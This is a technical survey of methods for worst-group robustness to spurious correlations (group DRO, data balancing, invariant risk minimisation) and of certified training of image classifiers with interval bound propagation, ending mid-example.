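Let L_g(θ) be the average loss on group g for a network with weights θ. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, looks for

min over θ of { max over g of L_g(θ) }.

Always training on whichever group is currently worst can be unstable. Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm instead keeps a number q_g for each group, its share of attention. The shares add up to 1, and the algorithm repeats four steps:

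1. Pick a group at random, with equal probability for each, and draw an example from it.
2. Compute the loss ℓ on this example and multiply the group's share by e^(η_q·ℓ), where η_q is a step size.
3. Divide all the shares by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Take a gradient step that lowers the loss on the example, with the usual step length multiplied by q_g.

Suppose all four shares are 0.25, η_q is 0.1, and the algorithm draws a waterbird on land with a loss of 2. This group's share rises to 0.25 × e^0.2, or about 0.305, and the sum of the shares becomes 1.055. Dividing each share by this sum gives the group a share of 0.289 and each of the others 0.237. The gradient step is then 0.289 times its usual length. A landbird on land with a loss of 0.1 would have raised its group's share only to 0.252.

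These small changes build up. If the losses stayed at 2 for waterbirds on land and 0.1 for each of the other groups, then after ten draws from each group the share would be 0.69 for waterbirds on land and about 0.10 for each of the others. In a real run, the larger steps reduce the neglected group's loss, so its share then grows more slowly.

### The guarantee for every mixture of groups

Sagawa and colleagues prove that this algorithm converges to the minimax solution if the loss is convex in the weights. Take the average of the weights over T steps. Its worst-group loss exceeds the lowest achievable worst-group loss, in expectation over the random draws, by at most

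2m · √(10(B²G² + M² log m) / T),

where m is the number of groups, B limits the length of the weight vector, G limits how fast the loss changes with the weights, and M limits the loss itself. For four groups with B = G = M = 1, this is about 39/√T. The algorithm therefore needs about 153,000 steps to guarantee an excess below 0.1.

A limit on the worst group's loss also limits the loss on every mixture of the groups, because the loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses. If a classifier errs on 1%, 4%, 6% and 10% of the examples in the four groups, it errs on at most 10% of any mixture. A classifier that uses shape to tell cows from camels and errs on 5% of each group has a bound of 5%, compared with the 95% that Weber and colleagues' bound allowed when the backgrounds reversed.

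For convex losses, some fixed weighting of the examples gives the minimax solution, but finding that weighting is as hard as solving the original problem. With non-convex losses, such as those of deep networks, a suitable weighting may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points where the minimax solution has a worst loss of 0.6, while minimising any weighted average gives a worst loss of 1.0.

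### Networks that fit all the training data

The convergence theorem doesn't cover deep networks. A more basic problem is that it bounds the loss only on the distribution from which the algorithm draws its examples. When the algorithm goes through the same training set many times, this distribution is the training set itself. A large network can reach almost zero loss on every training example, which makes both the average loss and the worst-group loss near zero. Group DRO then has nothing left to correct, even if the network misclassifies many new waterbirds on land.

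Sagawa and colleagues compared ordinary training with group DRO on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The shortcut is that contradictions often contain words like "never". The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent, with ordinary training before the slash and group DRO after it.

| Setting | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
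|---|---|---|---|
| Usual regularisation | 60.0 / 76.9 | 41.1 / 41.1 | 65.7 / 66.4 |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3 / 84.6 | 37.8 / 86.7 | no benefit |
| Early stopping | 6.7 / 86.0 | 25.0 / 88.3 | 66.0 / 77.7 |

With the usual settings, worst-group accuracy on the training data was at least 99% in every case. The strong penalty, 10,000 times the usual one on Waterbirds, kept the networks from fitting every training example, so the choice of objective mattered. Ordinary training misclassified most of the rare group, with a worst-group accuracy of only 35.7% on the Waterbirds training data, while group DRO reached 97.5%.

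The gap between training and test accuracy was still 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%.

The added term is a heuristic and doesn't provably bound the gap. A useful bound would be hard to get from 56 examples. Even if a classifier is fixed in advance and has a true error rate of 10%, its measured error rate on 56 random examples has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points.

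### Balancing the data

A simpler remedy is to sample equally often from each group and train as usual. When Sagawa and colleagues tuned all methods over a range of settings, balanced sampling reached 88.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 63.7% for ordinary training and 91.4% for group DRO. On CelebA, the three methods reached 83.3%, 47.8% and 88.9%, respectively. On MultiNLI, however, balanced sampling reached only 64.8%, slightly below ordinary training, while group DRO reached 77.7%.

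Another way to balance the groups is to discard examples until every group is the size of the smallest. On Waterbirds this leaves 224 of 4,795 images. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found that discarding or reweighting data matched the more elaborate methods of the time. They also found that group labels matter more for choosing between trained models than for training them.

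*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that discarding data can reduce this error for linear max-margin classifiers when the noise is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are fairly common. These classifiers depend on the examples nearest the boundary, and a larger group is likely to contain more extreme ones. Discarding data to make the groups equal in size removes this asymmetry.

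Balancing works if the network learns the bird's features once the background no longer predicts the label, and if the rare groups contain enough examples for this. The network doesn't have to separate bird from background beforehand. Networks in these experiments usually start from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which reduces the number of rare-group examples they need.

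### Training twice

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021), the method mentioned earlier for guessing the minority group, needs no group labels on the training data. It first trains a network for a limited number of steps and collects the training examples that the network misclassifies. It then trains a second network on a dataset in which each of these examples appears several times.

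If the first network relied on the background alone, it would misclassify exactly the 240 birds on the wrong background. Repeating each 19 times would give about 3,500 landbirds and 1,060 waterbirds on each background, so the background would no longer predict the bird type. The method therefore depends on the first network learning the shortcut before the stable feature, as in the XOR theorem. If the first network trains for too long, it may fit every example and leave no errors to repeat.

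Across four benchmarks, Liu and colleagues report that their method raises worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points over ordinary training and lowers average accuracy by 4.2 points. The gain closes 75% of the gap to group DRO. The method still requires group labels on a small validation set to choose the number of steps and repetitions. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) reports 83.8% worst-group accuracy for the method on Waterbirds, but Puli and colleagues obtained only 71.7%, so the outcome seems to depend heavily on training details.

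### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network can learn the stable feature well and still give it too little weight in its final layer. A network trained normally on Waterbirds had 73.8% worst-group accuracy, which rose to 93.7% when they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. The same change raised accuracy from 38.4% to 94% even for a network trained without any birds on the wrong background.

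One method keeps all the earlier layers of a trained network and fits a new last layer on a small set of held-out images with equal numbers from each group. This amounts to logistic regression and takes minutes. Jo and colleagues report 90.2% worst-group accuracy for a version of this method on Waterbirds, compared with 90.6% for group DRO. On CelebA, it did much worse than group DRO, at 80.7% compared with 89.3%.

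Retraining the last layer works less well on the images that trained the earlier layers than on held-out images. Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, avoids this reuse by dividing the training data into one part for the earlier layers and another for the last layer.

Last-layer retraining depends on ordinary training having already learned the stable feature. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder object in the bottom half. The bottom half always determined the label, and in the most extreme version the digit also predicted it perfectly. Networks trained on that version relied entirely on the digit and had zero accuracy when the two halves were mismatched. Retraining the last layer still recovered the stable feature when the bottom half showed another digit or clothing,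 but not reliably when it showed a car or a truck.

Fitting the last layer is a convex problem, so the convergence theorem for group DRO can apply to it if the features and weights are bounded. But the theorem guarantees only the best worst-group loss that a linear classifier can achieve with the existing features. If the earlier layers have not learned to recognise the bird, that loss may still be high.

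### Making the representation independent of the shortcut

Group DRO and balancing change how much each example counts, but they don't directly restrict what the network represents. *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2022) adds such a restriction using a second label for each training image, such as its background. The network is penalised if the distribution of its internal representations differs between backgrounds.

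On the raw training data, this penalty would do harm. In Waterbirds, 1.6% of the images with a land background show waterbirds, compared with 85% of those with a water background. Even a representation of the bird alone would therefore differ between backgrounds, and the penalty would discourage the stable feature. To avoid this, Makar and colleagues give each image with label y and background v the weight

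u(y, v) = P(y)·P(v) / P(y, v),

where P is the share in the training data. For the group sizes in Waterbirds, the weight is 14.7 for waterbirds on land, 5.2 for landbirds on water, 0.78 for landbirds on land and 0.27 for waterbirds on water. After weighting, waterbirds make up 23% of the images on either background.

Training then minimises the weighted loss plus a multiple of the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The MMD is the largest difference, over a chosen class of functions of the representation, between a function's average on images with a land background and its average on images with a water background. For the class that Makar and colleagues use, the MMD is zero only if the representation has the same distribution for both backgrounds.

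Suppose the MMD is at most τ on the weighted distribution. Makar and colleagues prove that if the shares of the backgrounds within each label change in any way, then

risk after the change < risk on the weighted distribution + 2τ.

This follows from looking at one class at a time. If the function class contains the loss restricted to waterbirds, which is zero for landbirds, the average of this restricted loss differs by at most τ between the two backgrounds. Changing the backgrounds of the waterbirds can then add at most τ to the risk. The same holds for landbirds, so the total increase is at most 2τ. For example, if the weighted risk is 0.20 and τ is 0.03, the risk is at most 0.26.

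The proof assumes that the representation determines the label, and that neither the bird type nor the background causes the other. It also requires every combination of label and background to occur in the training data, which engineers can check by counting. They can estimate τ on held-out data, but they can't easily check that the function class contains the restricted loss of a deep network.

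The penalty can also reduce the amount of data needed. In a linear model, it limits the weights along Δ, the direction in which the average image changes with the background. Suppose the inputs have length at most 4 along Δ and 3 in the other directions, and the weight vector has length at most 1. A standard measure of how easily the model can overfit n examples is then at most 5/√n without the penalty and 3/√n with τ = 0. The model with τ = 0 therefore needs 36% as many examples to reach the same bound.

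Makar and colleagues also tested the method on chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the shortcut for predicting pneumonia. They selected the training data so that 90% of the women had pneumonia and 90% of the men did not. They measured the AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. On test data where half of each sex had pneumonia, their method scored 0.75, compared with 0.69 for weighting alone and 0.62 for ordinary training. On test data with the same bias as the training data, it scored 0.85. A model that met the theory's conditions with τ = 0 would have scored the same on both test sets, so their model still relied somewhat on sex.

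### When such penalties help

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, give a formula that shows when a penalty of this kind improves worst-group accuracy. Let s be the amount by which the classifier's score changes, on average, when the background changes and the bird type stays the same. Let c be the change when the bird type changes and the background stays the same. Both are in standard deviations of the score. In the usual case, where the rare combinations do worst, the worst-group error is

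Φ((s − c) / 2),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

With c = 3 and s = 1, the worst-group error is 15.9%. A penalty that removes the background's influence completely and leaves c unchanged lowers the error to 6.7%. But if the penalty also reduces c to 1.5, the error rises to 22.7%. The penalty therefore helps only if it reduces s by more than it reduces c, which is why Park and colleagues' training loss also rewards a large c. The formula gives the error for a classifier with given values of s and c, but doesn't guarantee that training will achieve the desired values.

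Their method, combined with a worst-group loss, reached 91.2% on Waterbirds and 91.4% on CelebA. They list group DRO at 78.6% on Waterbirds, using a figure from an earlier benchmark study, but Sagawa and colleagues had measured 91.4%. When results for the same method differ this much between papers, it is hard to rank methods by a lead of one or two points.

### Shifts inside a group

The guarantee for mixtures allows group sizes to change but assumes that the distribution of images within each group stays the same. To test what happens when this assumption fails, Jo and colleagues changed the rarest group in three benchmarks: Waterbirds, CelebA and a set of coloured handwritten digits. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in testing. In CelebA, the blond men wore no glasses in training but did in testing. In the digit set, the rarest group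 was upright in training and rotated by 90 degrees in testing.

Their own method extends group DRO with a second kind of worst case. For each training image, it moves the output of the network's second-to-last layer a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, then uses this higher loss to update the group shares and the network. The distance is at most ε/√n_g, a limit about eight times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. Progressive data expansion, one of the methods they compare, starts from a small balanced set and gradually adds the remaining data.

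| Method | Waterbirds | Waterbirds, shifted | CelebA | CelebA, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6 | 91.7 | 89.3 | 59.8 |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.2 | 89.2 | 80.7 | 50.3 |
| Progressive data expansion | 90.3 | 84.4 | 91.0 | 56.3 |
| Jo and colleagues' method | 90.8 | 93.7 | 90.4 | 72.1 |

Group DRO lost almost 30 points in the shift from no glasses to glasses. Jo and colleagues' method lost 18, which is still a large drop. They prove that their training loss is an upper bound on the worst risk over all mixtures of groups in which each group has moved by no more than its permitted distance. However, this distance is measured in the network's internal features, and nobody can tell in advance whether adding glasses to a face stays within it.

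Group DRO did better on the shifted version of Waterbirds than on the original because the original labels three species of landbird as waterbirds. After Jo and colleagues corrected the labels, group DRO reached 94.1% on the unshifted data and their own method reached 95.1%. Labelling errors therefore account for some of the remaining mistakes in published Waterbirds results, which makes small differences around 90% even less informative.

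### When group labels are missing

Labelling the shortcut in every training example is expensive, and the labels may be imperfect. Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on CelebA after replacing gender with "wearing lipstick" and adding four irrelevant attributes, such as smiling, which made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training used the correct groups and 37.8% for ordinary training with the same strong penalty.

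Another guarantee needs no group labels. If every group makes up at least a fraction α of the data, no group's average loss can exceed the average over the α share of examples with the highest losses. In Waterbirds, that share is 56 examples. Training on this average, called the conditional value at risk, protects every group of at least that size, including many that would never matter in practice. Liu and colleagues found that training on it did substantially worse than Just Train Twice. It also has the same weakness as group DRO, because a network that fits all the training data reduces it to zero.

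Most recent methods instead try to infer the groups or the shortcut. In Jo and colleagues' comparison, the best method without group labels on the training data was SSA, which estimates those labels from a small set of group-labelled examples. It reached 89.0% on Waterbirds and 89.8% on CelebA, close to group DRO. When groups are estimated, the guarantee for mixtures applies to the estimated groups, and to the true groups only if the estimates are right.

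Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *ShortcutProbe*, look for the shortcut in the network's internal features. They collect held-out images from different classes that the network assigns to the same class, such as landbirds and waterbirds that it labels "waterbird". They then search for a small set of directions in feature space that is enough to produce this shared prediction, and retrain the last layer so that these directions no longer predict the label. The method assumes that whatever the confused images have in common is irrelevant to the class, which may be wrong if a landbird really does look like a waterbird. Their theoretical analysis covers only linear regression, although they use the method on deep networks.

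*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* uses two networks to select a subset of the data for ordinary training. The first gives more weight to examples it already fits easily, which strengthens its reliance on the shortcut. The second receives the first network's output as a correction, so it must learn what the shortcut can't explain. The selection is based on the two networks' losses, which give each example separate difficulty scores for the shortcut and the stable feature. With 10% of the Waterbirds training data, the method improved worst-group accuracy by 11.33 points over ordinary training on the full set.

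## Invariant risk minimisation: a guarantee with narrow conditions

Group DRO requires someone to know the shortcut and label it, whereas invariant risk minimisation (IRM) needs only a record of each example's source. A shortcut's relation to the label often differs between sources, while a stable feature's does not, and IRM relies on this difference.

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed the method in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, the source of the cow and camel example. They call each source of data an environment, which may be a place, a period or a way of measuring. Suppose 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass, and 90% in another's. Pooling and shuffling the photographs discards the information that this share varies. Group DRO could treat the two countries as groups, but its guarantee would cover only mixtures of them, in which 80% to 90% of the cows stand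 on grass. IRM is meant to work even where the share is 10%.

### The objective and its approximation

IRM splits the predictor into a representation Φ, which turns an input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. Let R_e be the average loss in environment e. The objective is

min over Φ and w of the sum over e of R_e(w∘Φ),

on the condition that, in every training environment, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower loss than w. For squared error and the logistic loss, this means that inputs with the same features have the same average label in every environment where they occur.

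The paper illustrates this with a label Y that equals X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and a second input X₂ that equals Y plus noise of variance 1. If σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, the best linear predictor from both inputs gives X₂ a weight of 0.91 in the first and 0.95 in the second, so no single predictor from both inputs is optimal in both environments. The best predictor from X₁ alone gives it a weight of 1 in both.

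This problem has two levels, because checking the condition for any Φ means finding the best classifier in every environment. The practical version, IRMv1, lets the network Φ output the prediction directly, fixes w at 1 and minimises

sum over e of { R_e(Φ) + λ · (derivative of R_e(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² }.

For the usual convex losses, the derivative is zero exactly when multiplying all the network's outputs by a constant cannot lower the loss.

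This is weaker than the original condition. With a finite λ, the network can violate the condition slightly in exchange for a lower loss. Even with an unlimited λ, the penalty rules out only improvements from rescaling, not from using a different classifier. For example, a network can be overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others, so that no single scaling factor lowers the loss. Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether a non-invariant predictor could have both a low penalty and a low loss.

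### Coloured digits

"Invariant Risk Minimization" tests the method on a version of MNIST with two classes, digits 0 to 4 and digits 5 to 9. Each label was flipped with probability 0.25, and each image was then coloured red or green. The colour agreed with the label in 80% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment.

A rule based on shape can therefore reach 75% accuracy in both training and testing, while a rule based on colour averages 85% in training and reaches 10% in testing. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs for the trained networks.

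| Predictor | Training environments | Reversed colours |
|---|---|---|
| Best colour rule (calculated) | 85 | 10 |
| Best shape rule (calculated) | 75 | 75 |
| Ordinary training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRMv1 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 |

Ordinary training mostly followed the colour, as Li's two-input model would predict, because colour agreed with the label more often than shape did. IRMv1 came within about six points of the network that never saw colour. The penalty discourages colour because no fixed output based on colour alone is optimal in both environments. Under the logistic loss, the best output given only the colour is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in one environment and log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in the other. Given only the shape, it is log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 in both.

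However, the researchers used the test environment to choose the settings for IRMv1. They tried random settings and kept the network whose lowest accuracy across all three environments was highest, according to Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*. The 66.9% is therefore the accuracy someone can achieve when they already have labelled examples of the reversed colours.

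### The theorem for linear models

The original guarantee assumes a label Y = γ·Z₁ + ε, where Z₁ holds the stable features and ε is independent noise with mean zero. The shortcuts Z₂ may depend on Z₁ and ε in any way. The input X has d coordinates, each a linear mixture of Z₁ and Z₂, and Z₁ must be recoverable from X by a linear map. The representation is a matrix of rank r, so it keeps r linearly independent combinations of the input coordinates.

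Suppose one classifier on this representation is optimal in more than

d − r + d/r

training environments, and these environments are diverse enough. The theorem states that the classifier is then optimal in every environment that the model allows. For d = 100 and r = 10, this takes more than 100 environments.

The diversity condition, linear general position, requires that for every non-zero vector x, the vectors E[XXᵀ]x − E[Xε], one for each environment, span more than d − r dimensions. Roughly, each new environment must exclude solutions that the others allow. Two random halves of one dataset don't count as two environments, because they follow the same distribution. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that the condition fails only for exceptional sets of matrices E[XXᵀ], but users can't check it directly because they don't observe ε.

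The theorem doesn't cover the coloured digits, because the network is nonlinear and flipping a label is not the same as adding independent noise to it. The researchers tried to extend the proof to nonlinear representations but could not find a suitable diversity condition. They considered their linear theorem pessimistic about how many environments are needed, since two had often been enough in their experiments.

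### How many environments are needed

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, object that the theorem does not establish the rank of the representation that the objective selects. They analyse a classification model with unlimited data, in which both kinds of features are normally distributed around a centre that depends on the label. The centres of the shortcut features differ between environments.

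If the input is a linear mixture of the features and there are more environments than shortcut features, then apart from degenerate cases, every non-trivial solution that meets IRM's condition uses only stable features. In the same linear setting, if there are at least as many shortcut features as environments and the shortcut centres are linearly independent, some solution that uses shortcuts also meets the condition and has a lower loss than the best stable predictor, so solving the objective perfectly leads to a shortcut.

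In one example, two shortcut features, the amount of grass and the amount of cloud, each have noise of variance 1. In the first country, grass averages +2 for cows and −2 for camels, and cloud carries no information. In the second country, cloud has those averages and grass carries no information. The sum of grass and cloud then averages +2 for cows and −2 for camels in both countries, with the same noise, so the same classifier based on the sum is optimal in both. It is right 92% of the time, while a classifier based on a stable feature that averages +1 for cows and −1 for camels, with noise of variance 1, is right only 84% of the time. In a third country where both shortcuts average −2 for cows and +2 for camels, the classifier based on the sum is almost always wrong. Adding that country to the training data would rule this classifier out.

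With data from five hospitals, the theorem therefore guarantees success only if there are at most four shortcut features, and medical images may well contain more.

For nonlinear mixtures, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a representation that keeps only the stable features for inputs within a set radius of some training environment's centre, and keeps all features elsewhere. With 1,000 shortcut features and a radius about 1.2 times the typical distance of an example from its centre, fewer than 3 in 10¹³ training examples lie outside this region, so the penalty is tiny. In an environment whose centre is far enough from all the training centres, the predictor behaves like one from ordinary training on nearly every input. If the shortcuts also reverse strongly enough there, its error rate exceeds 97.5% minus a small correction.

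The construction shows that the penalised objective can't exclude such a predictor, although it doesn't show that gradient descent would find it. The same argument applies to several later variants of IRM, including one that penalises differences in loss between environments.

### Satisfying the penalty without being invariant

Kamath and colleagues found a simpler failure, which answers the question the original paper left open. They reduced the coloured digits to two signs, one for the digit class and one for the colour, and used squared error. With the original 25% label noise, IRMv1 with unlimited λ found the shape rule. They then lowered the noise to 10% and made the colour agree with the label in 80% of cases in one training environment and 75% in the other, so that shape was the better predictor in both.

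The predictor that IRMv1 selects always takes its sign from the digit. Its output has size 0.956 when the colour agrees with the digit and 0.294 when it doesn't. For squared error, the penalty is zero if the average squared output equals the average product of output and label. Both averages are 0.698 in the first environment and 0.665 in the second. They remain equal, at 0.235, even when the colour agrees with the label in only 10% of cases.

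But the predictor isn't invariant. Among inputs for which it outputs 0.956, the average label is 0.946 in the first environment, 0.929 in the second and 0 under reversed colours. The errors at the two output sizes cancel, so rescaling doesn't help. Under reversed colours, its loss is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.18 for the shape rule. All three predictors give the same answers and are right 90% of the time, so in this example the differences in loss come only from their confidence.

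Adding more environments of the same kind doesn't help, because IRMv1 selects the same predictor however many there are, as long as the colour disagrees with the label in less than 28% of cases in each. The problem arises whenever the label noise is below about 14.6% or above 85.4%. The original experiment's label noise was between these values. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits with the new settings, IRMv1 had about the same test loss as ordinary training, which was better than the theory predicted.

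Sampling error is another problem. In one case with three environments, changing the probabilities by at most 0.005 left the constant zero as the only predictor with no penalty. A moderate λ tolerates such errors, but there is no known principled way to choose λ.

The same paper also shows that the original two-level objective recovers the shape rule from any two different environments in this example. More generally, if there are finitely many possible inputs and labels, and their probabilities are analytic functions of the environment's parameters (meaning that power series describe them locally), almost any two environments determine which predictors are invariant in every environment. With continuous inputs, like the sum of grass and cloud, the proof needs infinitely many environments. When several predictors are invariant, the objective selects the one with the lowest training loss,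 which may not be the one that performs best in the worst environment.

### A benchmark against ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the researchers who proposed IRM, later tested it on a wider range of data. Their paper *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced DomainBed, a benchmark for methods that train on several environments and must work in a new one. They compared nine methods on seven image datasets, including the coloured digits, and trained 45,900 networks in total. They tried 20 random settings of each method for every test environment and repeated the whole study three times.

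They chose among the settings in three ways. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the choice of test environment, with ordinary training before the slash and IRM after it.

| Data used to choose the settings | Coloured digits | All seven datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training environments | 52.0 / 51.8 | 67.0 / 66.0 |
| Each training environment held out in turn | 34.2 / 36.3 | 63.8 / 62.9 |
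| Examples from the test environment | 58.5 / 70.2 | 68.9 / 69.2 |

IRM had a large advantage on the coloured digits only when the settings were chosen using the test environment. None of the other eight methods beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any of the three rules. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) reports similar results on five of the datasets, with 63.3% for ordinary training and 61.6% for IRM.

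These averages are weak evidence about shortcuts, though. In the other six datasets, the environments differ mainly in how the images look, and the correct label for a given image probably stays the same. *Invariant Risk Minimization* had already suggested that ordinary training should do well on such tasks. Only in the coloured digits does the relation between image and label change by design, and the difficulty there is choosing λ without seeing the test environment.

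### Later objectives and theorems

*Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, which appeared before these criticisms, keeps the original aim but replaces the two-level problem with a game. Each environment has its own classifier in a shared ensemble, and the classifiers are trained towards an equilibrium in which changing any one classifier alone can't lower the loss in that classifier's environment. The paper reports accuracy similar to or better than the original method's, with much less variation.

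*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposes a related objective called MRI. On one version of the coloured digits, the best variant of MRI had a test loss of 0.64, compared with 1.44 for ordinary training and 0.58 for an ideal predictor. IRMv1 had a loss of 0.69, the same as a predictor that always gives both classes equal probability.

Recent theorems restore a guarantee under conditions close to the earlier ones. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) considers d feature dimensions, of which k are stable. Its main condition for identifying the stable ones is having at least d − k + 1 environments, one more than the number of shortcut dimensions. This is the same requirement as in Rosenfeld and colleagues' linear result. Fewer environments can suffice if the shortcuts vary in a more restricted way. The theorem shows that the objective singles out the stable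 features given unlimited data, but does not establish whether a training algorithm finds them.

*Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (2024) goes further and bounds the distance between a trained neural network and the invariant target function. Besides an approximation error, the bound contains a term proportional to

N · L · (log n)^1.5 / √n,

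where N is the network's width, L its depth and n the number of examples. For a network of width 10 and depth 3 and a million examples, this is about 1.5 before multiplying by a constant of unstated size. The proof of this rate also sets the optimisation error to zero, so it assumes that training solves the problem exactly.

*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) gives theorems on accuracy in new environments and on identifying the causal structure from finite samples with a random-feature approximation. In its experiments, however, the penalty weight was still chosen to maximise accuracy on the test environment.

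## Certified training with interval bounds on image classifiers

Group weights and invariance penalties can help when a shortcut becomes more or less common, but they don't protect against someone who deliberately alters a picture's pixels. Certified training addresses that threat by producing networks that a verifier can certify on many pictures. Adversarially trained networks also resist attacks well, but verifiers can rarely certify them.

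### The gap between attack and proof

Melis and colleagues measured this gap on CIFAR-10, allowing each pixel to change by up to 2/255. Their adversarially trained teacher network classified 88.67% of the unaltered test pictures correctly and 72.41% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. A verifier given up to 1,000 seconds per picture certified none of the first 10 test pictures. They trained the student network, which had the same architecture, with AD-CERT, their certified training method. It classified 79.21% of the unaltered pictures correctly and 68.39% under attack, and the verifier certified 65.08%.

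Ten pictures are a small sample. If the verifier could certify a quarter of all test pictures, it would still fail on all of ten random ones about 6% of the time. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports a similar comparison on 500 pictures, with up to 600 seconds of verification for each. The adversarially trained network kept 73.26% accuracy under attack, but the verifier certified only six pictures (1.2%). It certified 64.4% for the network from certified training.

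The gap is narrower on TinyImageNet, which has 64-by-64 pictures in 200 classes, with changes of up to 1/255. De Palma's adversarially trained network kept 34.17% accuracy under attack, and the verifier certified 17.4% of the 500 pictures. Melis and colleagues had certified none of the first ten pictures for their own TinyImageNet teacher. The two teachers differ, but even if 17.4% of pictures could be certified for theirs, a sample of ten would include none of them about 15% of the time.

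Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026), in *Veriphi*, report the opposite for CIFAR-10. At a radius of 0.004, about 1/255, they verified 80% of images for an adversarially trained network and 10% for one trained with interval bounds. But they trained the first network against changes of up to 8/255 and the second against only 2/255, so the comparison doesn't isolate the training method. Their results on MNIST are also hard to believe. One network's verified accuracy rises from 18% at radius 0.01 to 78% at radius 0.08, although any image that is robust at the larger radius is also robust at the smaller one.

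### What an uncertified picture shows

Melis and colleagues' test procedure sorts the 10,000 test pictures into four groups. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, the student misclassifies 2,079 unaltered pictures, and AutoAttack finds changes that make it misclassify another 1,082. The verifier certifies 6,508 as robust and leaves the remaining 331 undecided.

The student may or may not be robust on the undecided pictures, so its true robust accuracy lies between 65.08% and 68.39%. For De Palma's adversarially trained network, the same reasoning gives a range of about 1% to 73%. That network may be more robust than either student, or a better attack may fool it on most pictures. Theorems about adversarial training on artificial data, such as Li and Li's, can't settle the question for real photographs.

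### Why verification is hard

A ReLU unit is linear on each side of zero. If its input stays on one side for every permitted change to the image, the verifier can treat the unit as linear. Otherwise the unit is unstable, and the verifier must consider both cases. With n unstable units there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about a billion for n = 30. Most of these studies use a seven-layer network whose first layer has 65,536 ReLU units for a CIFAR-10 image.

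For each combination the network is linear, so finding the smallest margin is easy. The whole problem is hard because there are so many combinations. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, cite two proofs that verification is NP-complete, one by Katz and colleagues in 2017 and one by Sälzer and Lange in 2021 that covers even very simple networks. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm can verify every network quickly.

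This result concerns the worst case, and some networks are much easier to verify than others. Modern verifiers use branch and bound. They first compute a fast lower bound on the margin. If it is positive, the image is certified. Otherwise, they pick an unstable unit, split the problem by whether its input is positive or negative, and compute a new bound for each case. They continue until every case has a positive bound, they find a harmful change, or time runs out. A network with few unstable units and tight bounds needs few splits, and certified training searches for weights that give such a network.

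### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest way to bound a network's output is interval bound propagation (IBP). It keeps a lower and an upper bound for every value in the network, which it stores as a centre μ and a radius r. A linear layer that computes Wx + b changes them to

new centre = Wμ + b,

new radius = |W|r,

where |W| is W with all negative signs removed. The bounds are then the centre minus the radius and the centre plus the radius. Since a ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, its output bounds are simply the ReLU of the lower bound and the ReLU of the upper bound.

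Take a network with two inputs whose margin is

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 1.7.

At the input (1.0, 0.2), the margin is 0.8 + 1.2 − 1.7 = 0.3. Suppose each coordinate may change by up to 0.1. The calculation has three steps:

1. The difference x₁ − x₂ has centre 0.8 and radius 0.2, so it lies between 0.6 and 1.0. The sum x₁ + x₂ has centre 1.2 and radius 0.2, so it lies between 1.0 and 1.4.
2. Both intervals are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged.
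3. Adding the lower bounds gives 0.6 + 1.0 − 1.7 = −0.1.

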